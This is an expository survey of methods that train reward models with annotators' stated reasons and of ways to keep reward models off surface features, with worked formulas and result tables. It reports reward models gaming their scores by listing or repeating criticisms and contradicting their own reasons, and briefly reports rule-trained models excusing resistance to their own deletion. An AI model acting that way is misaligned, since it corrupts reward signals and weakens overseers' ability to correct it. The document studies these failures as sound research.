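In the rice example, the annotator's deciding reason was the unsafe storage time. An assessment that mentions this and also calls A concise has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67. Two more unmatched arguments would lower the precision to 0.25 and the score to 0.4. A score above 0.5 counts as a match.

Wang, Wang and colleagues had first tried recall alone, and the reward model learned to list many criticisms, which made it more likely that some would match. The combined score discourages this, but in long training runs the model began repeating the same criticism many times. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini to check for repetition first.

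They also tested whether a language model could judge the assessments without human comments. On 49 hand-labelled assessments, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly whether the assessment was correct, and 86% of the time when it compared core arguments with the human comments. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 92%. The sample is small, but the differences suggest the comments contain information the models couldn't reliably infer without them.

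Wang, Liu and colleagues instead score the reward model's list of reasons with average precision, a measure from search engine research that gives more credit for putting good results first:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{k \,:\, \text{reason } k \text{ matches}} P_k$$

Here $H$ is the number of human points and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match a human point. Suppose there are two human points and the model lists three reasons. If its first and third reasons match, it scores $(1 + 2/3)/2$, or 0.83. If its second and third match, it scores $(1/2 + 2/3)/2$, or 0.58. This score is then multiplied by the outcome reward, which is 1 or 0.

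In R-Align, a language model reads a reference explanation, picks out the factors that decided the comparison, and makes a single yes-or-no judgement of whether the reward model's assessment explicitly identifies them. If the reference explanation cites a maths error in response A and the assessment criticises A's tone instead, the assessment fails even if both prefer response B. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and the assessment passes, and 0 otherwise.

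The table compares these rewards with the one in EnGRICH, which Li, Wang and colleagues published in October 2026. EnGRICH's reward scores assessments against a list of points learned from human comments.

| Method | Right verdict, human reasons | Right verdict, other reasons | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RM-NLHF | 1 plus a bonus of up to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rationale consistency | Up to 1 | 0 | 0 |
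| R-Align | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| EnGRICH | Up to 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

None of the methods gives credit for reasons that lead to a wrong verdict. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the model learned to write good reasons and then give a verdict that contradicted them. The evidence from RM-NLHF is more mixed. Giving credit for reasons behind wrong verdicts lowered the average score by only 0.6 points. On pairs without human comments, using only a predicted reward, without the separate check of the verdict, slightly raised a Qwen model's score but lowered a Llama model's by 2.1 points.

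Rewarding reasons also makes easy pairs more useful. If all eight of a reward model's assessments of a pair reach the right verdict, outcome-only training gives each an advantage of zero. If four of them also earn a bonus of 0.5 for their reasons, those four have an advantage of 0.25 and the other four have −0.25. Some of the benefit of rewarding reasons may therefore come from having more pairs to learn from.

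### Pairs without human comments

Of RM-NLHF's 164,000 training pairs, only about 36,000 have comments, all from HelpSteer3. In a test where half of the HelpSteer3 pairs had their comments hidden, rewarding reasons on the pairs with comments and verdicts alone on the rest did worse than rewarding verdicts alone on every pair. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the inconsistency between the two rewards.

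For pairs without human comments, an auxiliary model called MetaRM predicts the bonus for good reasons. MetaRM is a copy of the reward model that outputs a number instead of text. It reads the prompt, both responses and an assessment, and learns to predict the reward that the assessment would earn if human comments were available. MetaRM has to keep learning during training, because the reward model's assessments change and a frozen MetaRM becomes steadily less accurate. With half the comments hidden, training with MetaRM did about as well as training with all the comments.

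For R-Align, Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for every preference pair. For HelpSteer3, it merges the comments of three annotators. For the other datasets, which supply most of the training pairs, Gemini is told only which response was preferred and infers why. R-Align's results are therefore mainly evidence about matching a strong model's explanations, which may differ from the annotators' actual reasons.

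EnGRICH learns from 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with comments what a good assessment should mention, and applies this to 48,000 pairs with labels only. Another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each set of comments into a rubric, a short list of specific points. A rubric writer then learns to produce such lists from the prompt and responses alone. For the rice question, one point might be "Response B: gives a storage time of ten days, which is unsafe". A separate checker marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's assessment. With $m$ points matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the score is

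$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

An assessment that matches two points, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7, or 0.57. Omitting the misstated point as well would have scored 0.67, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. A correct verdict receives $1 + 0.5q$.

The rubric writer continues to train alongside the reward model. It gets a higher reward when its rubrics score assessments with correct verdicts above those with incorrect ones. On the 12,000 commented pairs, its rubrics should also rank assessments with equally correct verdicts in the same order as the rubric made from the human comments. This comparison keeps the rubric writer from learning only which assessments happened to reach the correct verdict.

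EnGRICH also uses the rubric when all eight assessments of a pair are wrong. The reward model revises one of them. For this revision, it sees the rubric and the checker's marks but not the right verdict. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original, and the reward model learns to write it without the rubric, much as a policy does in Critique-GRPO.

### What the reward models and policies gained

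The table compares each method with outcome-only training in the same paper. The papers use different benchmarks, so the gains are more comparable than the scores.

| Method | Starting model | Benchmarks averaged | Outcome-only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 7 | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Rationale consistency | Qwen3-14B | 2 | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Rationale consistency | Qwen3-30B | 2 | 80.3% | 84.6% |
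| R-Align | Qwen3-8B | 3 | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| R-Align | Qwen3-14B | 3 | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| EnGRICH | Qwen3-4B | 7 | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| EnGRICH | Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 67.4% | 70.3% |

The RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 64.8% for its full method, but the seven scores listed beside it average 63.4%. The gain is therefore 1.9 points instead of 3.2.

Rationale consistency has the largest gains, of 4 to 6 points. Most of the improvement comes from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult judgements about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, where scores rose by 9.1 points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger. A reward model can do better on such questions by checking the content of each response, and training it on people's reasons encourages it to do so.

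Training on reasons also raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.25 to 0.37. On creative writing, where different annotators had written the reasons, consistency barely rose, from 0.24 to 0.25, though outcome-only training had lowered it to 0.17. One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons, partly because GPT-5 keeps only faults when it splits up the human comments. A reward model therefore gets little or no credit for praising a response, even when the annotators had praised it too.

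R-Align improved the reasons much more than the verdicts. For the 14-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, 29% of correct verdicts came with the wrong reason, compared with 47% after outcome-only training. Accuracy was only 0.8 points higher than with outcome-only training.

The policies trained with these reward models also improved:

| Method | Test of the policy | Before | Outcome-only reward model | Reward model trained on reasons |
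|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 12.6% | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Rationale consistency | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 41.1% | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| R-Align, 8B reward model | Average of eight tests | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| R-Align, 14B reward model | Average of eight tests | 53.9 | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| EnGRICH | IFEval (explicit instructions) | 84.8% | 83.7% | 87.1% |
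| EnGRICH | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 39.6% | 40.5% | 42.8% |
| EnGRICH | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 15.2% | 19.2% | 21.4% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues compared a policy trained with their RM-NLHF reward model against one trained with the outcome-only reward model. Averaged over four AI judges, the RM-NLHF policy won 52% of comparisons and the other won 39%. The RM-NLHF policy also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain its higher win rate.

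The confidence intervals for rationale consistency and outcome-only training overlap on Arena-Hard's hard prompts but are far apart on creative writing. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements that a careless judge fails to check, such as a word limit or an element that must appear.

AI judges decide many of these tests, and their preferences might match the reward models'. This is less of a problem for Lai and colleagues' results on maths, science and code, where the answers can be checked. Across four such tests and two sizes of reward model, R-Align's policy beat the outcome-only policy in seven of eight comparisons. On problems from the AIME 2025 maths competition, the policy scored 67.6% before training, 58.3% after training with the smaller outcome-only reward model, and 64.2% after training with R-Align's. R-Align therefore reduced the drop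 in the maths score but didn't prevent it. The same R-Align policy was worse at following instructions on IFBench, scoring 26.9% against 30.3% for the outcome-only policy.

### A less favourable retest

Li, Wang and colleagues retrained RM-NLHF and rationale consistency for comparison with EnGRICH, and neither showed a clear advantage over outcome-only training:

| Method | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
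|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Outcome-only | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Training for rationale consistency requires comments on every pair, so it could use only 12,000 pairs, a fifth of the data. With Qwen3-4B, it scored about the same as outcome-only training. This could mean that human reasons made up for the missing 48,000 labels, or that those labels added little. An outcome-only model trained on the same 12,000 pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

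The result for RM-NLHF is harder to dismiss, because it used the same pairs as outcome-only training. It gained 0.3 points with one model and lost 0.2 with the other, compared with a gain of 1.9 in the original paper, which had more than twice as many training pairs and started from a different model. Li, Wang and colleagues also had more reason to tune EnGRICH than its rivals. Still, the retest suggests that rewarding a model for matching human comments doesn't reliably improve its verdicts by itself. Using the comments in training doesn't guarantee a gain either, since fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on them left it at 61.4%, below its untrained score.

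Li, Wang and colleagues also tested EnGRICH with parts removed. Without the reward for reasons, the averages were 66.9% for Qwen and 68.2% for Gemma, so that reward accounts for about two points. Stopping the rubric writer's training after it had learned from the human comments lowered the averages more, to 66.2% for Qwen and 66.7% for Gemma, which was slightly worse than Gemma did with outcome-only training. The rubrics were useful mainly because the rubric writer kept learning, partly from ordinary preference labels.

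To test what human comments add, the researchers gave EnGRICH the same 60,000 labeled pairs each time, with comments on none, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of them. With more comments, the reward model scored higher on the benchmarks, its assessments agreed better with the annotators', and the rubrics contained fewer errors. Keeping the labels fixed helps isolate the effect of the comments. However, the version with no comments also skips the initial training of the rubric writer and the checker, which uses examples prepared by Qwen3.7-Max. Some of the difference between no comments and 3,000 could therefore come from the help of a stronger model. This is less likely to explain the further gains from 3,000 to 12,000, although more comments also mean more examples from Qwen3.7-Max.

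### When a different reason is also valid

These methods treat one set of reasons as the only correct ones, but a response can be worse for several reasons. Suppose response B had also advised reheating the rice only until lukewarm. An annotator who had already spotted the ten-day limit might not have mentioned this. A reward model that rejected B for its reheating advice would be right for a good reason, but these methods would count that reason as wrong because it doesn't match the annotator's comment.

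The penalty for such a mistake depends on the reward. Under RM-NLHF or EnGRICH, the reward model would still get 1 for its verdict and miss only the bonus. Under rationale consistency or R-Align, it would get nothing, the same as for a wrong verdict. Giving extra reasons is a smaller problem. If the reward model mentioned both the storage time and the reheating, R-Align would normally give it full credit, and EnGRICH's score would ignore any point outside the rubric. RM-NLHF's similarity score would fall because the extra reason has no match.

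Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning can be valid, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models tend to give the reference reasons. GPT-5 in its thinking mode gave a different reason for only 12% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 and 3% on RewardBench 2. But Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. The low rates therefore show that strong models' reasons usually match Gemini's, but not that they match people's. Gemini 3 Pro's own rates were the lowest, at 6% and 2%.

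Strong models look much less like people when they are scored on finding every fault the annotators listed. The best models found only about 40%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one annotator's faults another annotator would find. The three people who commented on the Thatcher pair, for example, would not have scored perfectly against one another.

Human checks of the scoring give limited reassurance. Lai and colleagues asked people whether each of 53 assessments matched the reference explanation, and their answers largely agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's. This check couldn't detect valid reasons that were missing from the reference. Wang, Wang and colleagues' check is more relevant because they labelled whether each of 49 assessments correctly identified problems in the responses. GPT-5-mini, which compared the assessments with human comments, gave the same answer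 for 42 of them. So at most seven valid assessments were rejected for differing from the human comments, though the sample is too small to show how often this happens in general.

The objection is strongest where good judges differ. For their creative writing test, Wang, Liu and colleagues collected reasons for 350 pairs, then removed those the annotators disagreed on, leaving 207. Their results therefore don't cover the pairs where one person's valid reason is most likely to be missing from another's list. Wang, Wang and colleagues also warn that comments from HelpSteer3 may not suit people from other regions or cultures. If one group chooses a condolence letter for its restraint and another chooses the same letter for its religious language, a reward model trained on the first group's reasons would learn to leave out the second group's.

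## Whether stated reasons keep a reward model off surface features

Rewarding a model for matching people's reasons improves what it writes, but doesn't directly show which features its verdicts depend on. Researchers can test that by training a reward model on data where a surface feature always goes with the better option, then testing it on data where the pattern is reversed. Most of these tests use simulated robots or artificial choices, where it's easy to change one feature without changing the others.

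### The box that is both large and red

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives an example. An engineer wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red one. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by scoring size, colour or any mixture of them. It may then score a small red box above a large blue one.

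More comparisons of this kind wouldn't help. Someone who wants large boxes and someone who wants red boxes would give the same answer every time, so no algorithm could tell them apart from their labels alone. If the annotator adds "because it's larger", an algorithm could tell which of the two preferences they have.

Researchers call this reliance on a surface feature causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when it happens during reward learning, and describes a related failure in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features, noisy labels and incomplete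 information about the scene can make the problem worse. Policies trained on the resulting rewards moved into situations unlike the training data, where predicted reward was high and true reward was low.

In real data the two features rarely go together perfectly, so one might expect a large enough dataset to separate them. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove that it may not. They study DPO with a policy that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, and assume that the predicted gaps between responses are small. Let $\Delta_c$ be how much more of the causal feature (the one people care about) the chosen response has than the rejected one, and $\Delta_s$ the same for the surface feature. With one feature of each kind, their solution gives the surface feature a weight of

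$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{E[\Delta_c^2]\,E[\Delta_s] - E[\Delta_c \Delta_s]\,E[\Delta_c]}{E[\Delta_c^2]\,E[\Delta_s^2] - E[\Delta_c \Delta_s]^2}$$

where $E$ means the average over all the pairs that the data source could produce. The weight can differ from zero because chosen responses have more of the surface feature on average, or because the two features are correlated. Collecting more pairs from the same source estimates these averages more precisely but doesn't change them, so the weight stays where it is. In the box example, size and colour always vary together, so the denominator is zero and the data don't determine the weights at all.

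Suppose $E[\Delta_c^2]$ and $E[\Delta_s^2]$ are both 1, $E[\Delta_c \Delta_s]$ is 0.8, and chosen responses score 0.5 higher on average than rejected ones on each feature. The model then gives both features the same weight. If the average difference on the surface feature were only 0.4, as its correlation with the causal feature would produce by itself, the surface feature would get no weight.

This cancellation is an exception to the result. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on features the reward model can measure, the surface feature adds no information, and ordinary training gives it zero weight once there is enough data. The theorem therefore matters when a surface feature helps predict labels beyond what the model's other features can predict. This is probably common. Length, for example, may indicate thoroughness that the model can't measure better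 another way.

Relying on a surface feature does no harm until its correlation with quality changes. Moya and colleagues tested this with a small neural network by reversing the correlation after training. According to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post by the same team, accuracy on the reversed data stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

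### Splitting a score along the stated reason

ReCouPLe, the method introduced with the box example, uses reasons to control which features a reward model can use to explain a preference. A trainable network turns each robot trajectory (a record of what the robot saw and did) into a vector $\phi$. A fixed language model turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is the inner product $\phi \cdot \theta$.

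ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The reward splits the same way into a part that the reason explains, $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel} \cdot \theta$, and a remainder, $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp} \cdot \theta$. Training then combines three terms.

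The reason loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss applied only to $r_{\parallel}$, the part of the reward that matches the reason, so that part has to predict the preference on its own.

The consistency constraint limits what the remainder can do. In the strict version, it penalises any difference in the remainder between the two trajectories:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eq}} = \big(r_{\perp}(A) - r_{\perp}(B)\big)^2$$

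A looser version only encourages the gap in $r_{\parallel}$ to be larger than the gap in $r_{\perp}$, and adds the ordinary loss on the total reward.

The ratio term penalizes the model when $r_{\parallel}$ exceeds a set share of the reward's total size. Without this term, the model could put the whole reward in the direction of the reason and leave nothing for other parts of the task.

Suppose a reward model has learned to score by colour, and it scores the large red box 1.6 higher than the small blue one, with the whole difference coming from the remainder. The ordinary loss is only 0.18, so training on it would change the model little. Under ReCouPLe, the reason loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss, and the strict constraint adds a penalty of 2.56 before weighting. To reduce these losses, the model has to base the preference on something other than colour.

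The researchers tested ReCouPLe on simulated tasks where a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and blue for placing, and the reason given for each preference was that the cube was larger. Each task had 1,000 comparisons. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right trajectory after the researchers swapped the colours, averaged over three training runs.

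| Method | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one task at a time | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, both tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reasons added naively | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser constraint | 63.3% | 80.7% |
| ReCouPLe, strict constraint | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Same, with reasons on a quarter of pairs | 78.3% | 94.0% |

The naive method adds a second loss that trains the model to score the preferred trajectory higher in the direction of the reason. This loss doesn't limit what else the total reward can depend on, so the model can satisfy it and still use colour.

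The ablation supports the same conclusion. Removing the consistency constraint lowered average accuracy with swapped colours from 87% to 73%. In a larger experiment that added pushing and pulling, accuracy fell from 88% to 75%, below the 86% that plain Bradley–Terry training achieved on the same four tasks. With the constraint gone, removing the ratio term as well changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from restricting the rest of the reward, and rewarding the model for using the reason achieved little.

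ReCouPLe's advantage also depends on the setting. With four tasks, it led plain training by less than two points on average, and it did worse on pulling, scoring 86.0% to plain training's 90.7%. The gains were much larger when the reward model received camera images instead of exact measurements of the cubes. Plain training then averaged 70.5% over the four tasks, the naive method 88.9% and strict ReCouPLe 98.5%.

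A stated reason can't by itself teach this kind of model what "larger" looks like, because the network that reads trajectories learns only from the comparisons. If large cubes were red in every task, the network could represent redness in the direction of "the cube is larger" and still satisfy all three terms. The task with large blue cubes prevents this, because the same sentence then has to fit large cubes of both colours. Plain training on both tasks had the same contrast available but could learn a separate colour for each task. The shared reason links the tasks, but it can separate size from colour only if large cubes aren't the same colour in every task.

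Shared reasons can also help with a new task. In another simulator, the researchers trained reward models on pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall, and picking it up and carrying it past a wall. They tested them on picking up and placing the puck with no wall. Strict ReCouPLe chose the better trajectory 66.3% of the time and the looser version 62.7%, compared with 54.7% for plain training and 55.3% for the naive method. ReCouPLe had no consistent advantage on the training tasks, and it was 5 to 7 points worse than plain training on pushing around a wall.

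Developers also have to choose between the two constraints. The strict one worked best for picking up cubes, where the same reason explained every preference, and choosing the looser one there would have lost nearly all of the gain. The looser one did better in a test where each task had four or five possible reasons and the surface feature was background colour. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, it scored 79% and 90% on two pushing tasks, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict one and 37% and 23% for plain training.

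The wording of the reasons mattered less. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases, such as "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked", raised accuracy on picking from 82.0% to 86.7%.

A program wrote all the reasons in these experiments. For the cubes, every reason was true and named the one feature that mattered. For the other tasks, the program picked reasons from the parts of the simulator's true reward, favouring those that contributed most to the preference. The results therefore show what correct reasons can do in simulated tasks. People may give mistaken ones, and the researchers list noisy reasons as a limitation.

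### Asking which feature mattered

Earlier methods avoided the problem of what a reason refers to by listing the possible features in advance. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways of driving a simulated car and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible. The reward was a weighted sum of seven known features, such as speed and distance to other cars. Their model of how people answer makes the probability of naming feature $f$

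$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta \theta_f d_f}}{\sum_i e^{\beta \theta_i d_i}}$$

where $\theta_f$ is the feature's weight in the person's reward, $d_f$ is how much the two options differ in it, and $\beta$ is how reliably people answer.

In the box example, suppose the person cares only about size or only about colour, with a weight of 1 on that feature, and the boxes differ by 2 on both. With $\beta = 1$, someone who cares about size would answer "size" 88% of the time, and someone who cares about colour would give that answer 12% of the time. Hearing "size" once multiplies the odds that the person cares about size rather than colour by about seven, which no number of these comparisons could do.

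Basu and colleagues tested the method on ten students. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the extra question, then judged the driving learned from each set in ten new scenes. They chose the driving learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. The study usefully complements ReCouPLe, which used synthetic reasons, because the students had preferences of their own. However, it didn't include a surface feature whose correlation later changed, so the improvement may have come just from more information per question.

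In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also learn from what people leave out. If someone prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape, the researchers infer that its weight didn't affect the choice. They then create new training pairs by swapping the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeping the label. For the boxes, "large red is better than small blue, because it's larger" also produces "large blue is better than small red", the comparison that was missing from the data. If someone mentions one of six features, their answer can produce up to 31 new pairs.

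The swap assumes that people mention everything that matters. Peng and colleagues limit this assumption by swapping only the values in the pair the person saw, since weight might matter if one mushroom were much heavier. They also train on people's preferences for individual features, such as which mushroom has the better colour. In a study with 36 people, the combined method learned more accurate rewards than comparisons alone, especially when few features mattered. But the participants worked from reward functions the researchers had given them, so they knew the right reasons before they answered.

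Both methods need a list of features, and Peng and colleagues' method also needs a way to swap them between examples. It's easy to swap the weights of two mushrooms described by six numbers. They point out that it may be hard to swap the toxicity of two texts without changing anything else.

Explanations can also influence which feature an agent uses when there is no reward model or list of features. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to find the odd one out among several objects. In training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the reward by using any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture.

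Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Other agents were also trained to predict a sentence that explained the right choice by one feature, such as shape. These agents chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards were the same. They didn't need explanations during the test.

A program wrote these sentences too, and the agents could learn what the words meant. In each episode, the object that was unique in one respect was unique in all three, but particular colours and shapes appeared in different combinations across episodes. As with the cubes, the explanation worked because the data varied enough to connect its words to the right feature. A reward model built from a large language model has an advantage because it has already learned from other text what "unsafe" or "too long" means.

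### Whether better comparisons would do

If the problem is that size and colour always go together, developers could collect comparisons where they don't. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which does this with pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in surface features. In the box example, a tie would be two boxes of the same size, one red and one blue. Developers pick a winner at random and add the pair to the ordinary training data, without changing the loss.

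Training on random labels pushes the model to score the two boxes equally. If it does, the loss is 0.69 whichever label it gets. If it scores the red box 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 when red wins and 2.13 when blue wins, or 1.13 on average. The boxes are the same size, so the model can only close the gap by relying less on colour. Under the theory's assumptions, if a quarter of the data are ties and they vary five times as much in the surface feature as ordinary pairs do, the feature's weight falls to at most 37.5% of what it was.

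Moya and colleagues tried this on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that recommended one of two hotels. Which hotel was better depended on features including price, distance and star rating. In training, irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality. The researchers then removed or reversed that correlation.

| Training data | Correlation unchanged | Removed | Reversed |
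|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the difference between the last two rows comes from the choice of ties. A model that ignored the irrelevant details should do about equally well whether the correlation was removed or reversed. The higher score with reversal suggests the best ties may have overcorrected slightly, although the two test sets could also differ in difficulty.

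Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Selective Tie Learning* by asking which ties are worth including. A tie has no effect if the model already scores its two responses equally, so their least demanding method picks the ties where a model trained on ordinary comparisons gives the two responses the most different scores. On the reversed hotel data, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. In another test, the safer response was always the better one, and in the training data it usually also contained more emojis. When that emoji pattern was reversed, accuracy was 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

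Tie training doesn't require anyone to name the surface feature, as long as some tied responses differ in it. The blog post suggests getting ties by asking annotators to mark responses as equally good, which Nvidia's annotators couldn't do, or by having a language model change a response in many ways without changing its quality. In both language-model tests of Selective Tie Learning, however, the researchers made the ties by replacing the irrelevant hotel details or deleting the emojis, so they had to know exactly what the surface features were. Nobody has yet shown that the method works with ties from ordinary preference data.

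Someone also has to recognise when two responses are equally good, and the surface feature may mislead them. A reader of the blog post raised the case of a judge who rewards answers that look good at a glance. Ties based on more careful judgement would reduce the reliance on first impressions, but the post's author agreed that such ties couldn't correct errors that the careful judgement shares with the first impression.

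Other methods try to remove the influence of surface features using only the original comparisons. Many target one known feature, for instance by penalising length. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, object that developers can't anticipate every feature a policy might exploit. Their method, CausalRM, divides the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A second network learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. A further loss term preserves information about the response across the two parts combined.

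Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models and better policies on maths and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and flattery. But CausalRM separates features by whether they predict the labels, and in the box example colour predicts them perfectly, so it would have no basis in its training data for putting colour in the part that the reward ignores. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* introduces another method that works without human reasons and handles several surface features together.

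The methods differ in what developers need to have beforehand:

| Method | Needed besides comparisons | Does anyone have to identify the surface feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | A measure of length | Yes |
| Feature questions | A list of features, and people's answers | It has to be on the list, but not marked as irrelevant |
| ReCouPLe | Correct reasons, and tasks where the surface feature points different ways | No |
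| Tie training | Pairs of equally good responses | No, but some ties have to differ in it |
| Selective Tie Learning, as tested on language models | A way to change surface features and nothing else | Yes |
| CausalRM | Nothing | No, but labels have to show that it isn't the real reason |

So when developers can get better comparisons, they can use them instead of reasons to keep a reward model off surface features. None of these papers tests ties and reasons on the same data, so it isn't clear which is the better use of annotators' time. Developers could also use both. In the rice example, the rationale gives the storage time as the deciding factor, so a developer could add headings to A, leave the storage time unchanged, and ask annotators whether the two versions are equally good.

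### From features to values

Size and colour are much simpler than honesty or kindness. In the closest test with values, Anthropic researchers trained language models on documents that explained the intended reasons for certain preferences, then fine-tuned them on identical data about cheese preferences. Models trained on different explanations learned different values from the same cheese data and applied them to new areas such as art and transportation. As with size and colour in the box example, the preferences alone fit either value.

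That experiment compares one set of reasons with another, but the same research also compared giving reasons with giving none, as The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports. Models generalised better from documents that explained the values behind rules than from lists of rules. Models trained on rules alone tended to reinterpret them to excuse harmful behaviour, for example by treating their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. For the documents to work, they had to present the behaviour as a direct consequence of the value.

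These results support the idea that reasons can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. But the developers wrote the reasons, and the trained models were policies, so the work doesn't show that a reward model can learn values from annotators' reasons. The researchers studied only one form of misalignment and hadn't tested whether the effect persists through reinforcement learning.

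With values, what matters is also harder to separate from what doesn't. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a surface feature would never change anyone's preference. That is true of a cube's colour in these tasks, but a reader in a hurry may want a shorter answer for its own sake. Peng and colleagues assume that a preference is a sum of preferences for separate features, though they acknowledge that this isn't always true.

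In the rice example, the annotator gives B some credit for its layout, so layout should decide between two answers that are equally safe. If a developer used the storage time as the stated reason, ReCouPLe's strict constraint would train the reward model to give the better layout no credit in this pair. The looser constraint would allow some credit for layout, as long as it was less than the credit for safety. That is closer to what the annotator said, but on the cubes the looser constraint gave little protection against the surface feature.

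## How much annotation each format saves

A developer can measure savings in pairs, annotators' time or money, and the answers can differ. A format that halves the number of pairs saves no time if each pair takes twice as long. A minute of a doctor's time costs more than a minute of a crowd worker's, and feedback from a language model takes no annotator time but still costs money.

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, trained classifiers to tell positive words from negative ones. They simulated the annotators from crowdsourced scores and estimated response times from an experiment with people. Multiplying their times by the number of answers needed gives the last column:

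| What the annotator does | Most information per answer | Time per answer | Answers to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Picks the most positive or most negative of four words and labels it | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Ranks four words and marks where the positive ones end | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking takes 85% fewer answers than labelling but only 42% less time. Picking one word takes more than twice as many answers as ranking but is slightly faster. When the algorithm chose its questions to get the most information per second, it cut annotation time by 57% compared with labelling.

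### One reason or many comparisons

Suppose that one of eight equally likely features, such as accuracy, length or layout, explains an annotator's preferences. Finding the right one takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information. A comparison gives at most one bit, so the annotator has to make at least three. Three are enough if the developer chooses pairs that halve the remaining features each time. In the first pair, response A is better on four features and response B on the other four, so the annotator's choice rules out four. The second pair leaves two features, and the third leaves one. If the annotator instead says they prefer a response "because it's more accurate", one answer is enough.

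Developers rarely choose pairs this carefully. If each feature favours A or B at random, the annotator needs 4.2 comparisons on average. If two features always go together, like size and colour in the box example, no number of comparisons can separate them.

Mistakes make a bigger difference. If annotators choose the wrong response a fifth of the time, the most information that a label can carry is

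$$1 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 + 0.8 \log_2 0.8 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

When labels are unreliable, getting the three bits needed to identify one of eight features takes about eleven comparisons on average, even with the best possible choice of pairs. If annotators also name the wrong feature a fifth of the time when giving reasons, with each of the seven wrong features equally likely, a reason carries about 1.72 bits, which is still as much as six of the unreliable labels.

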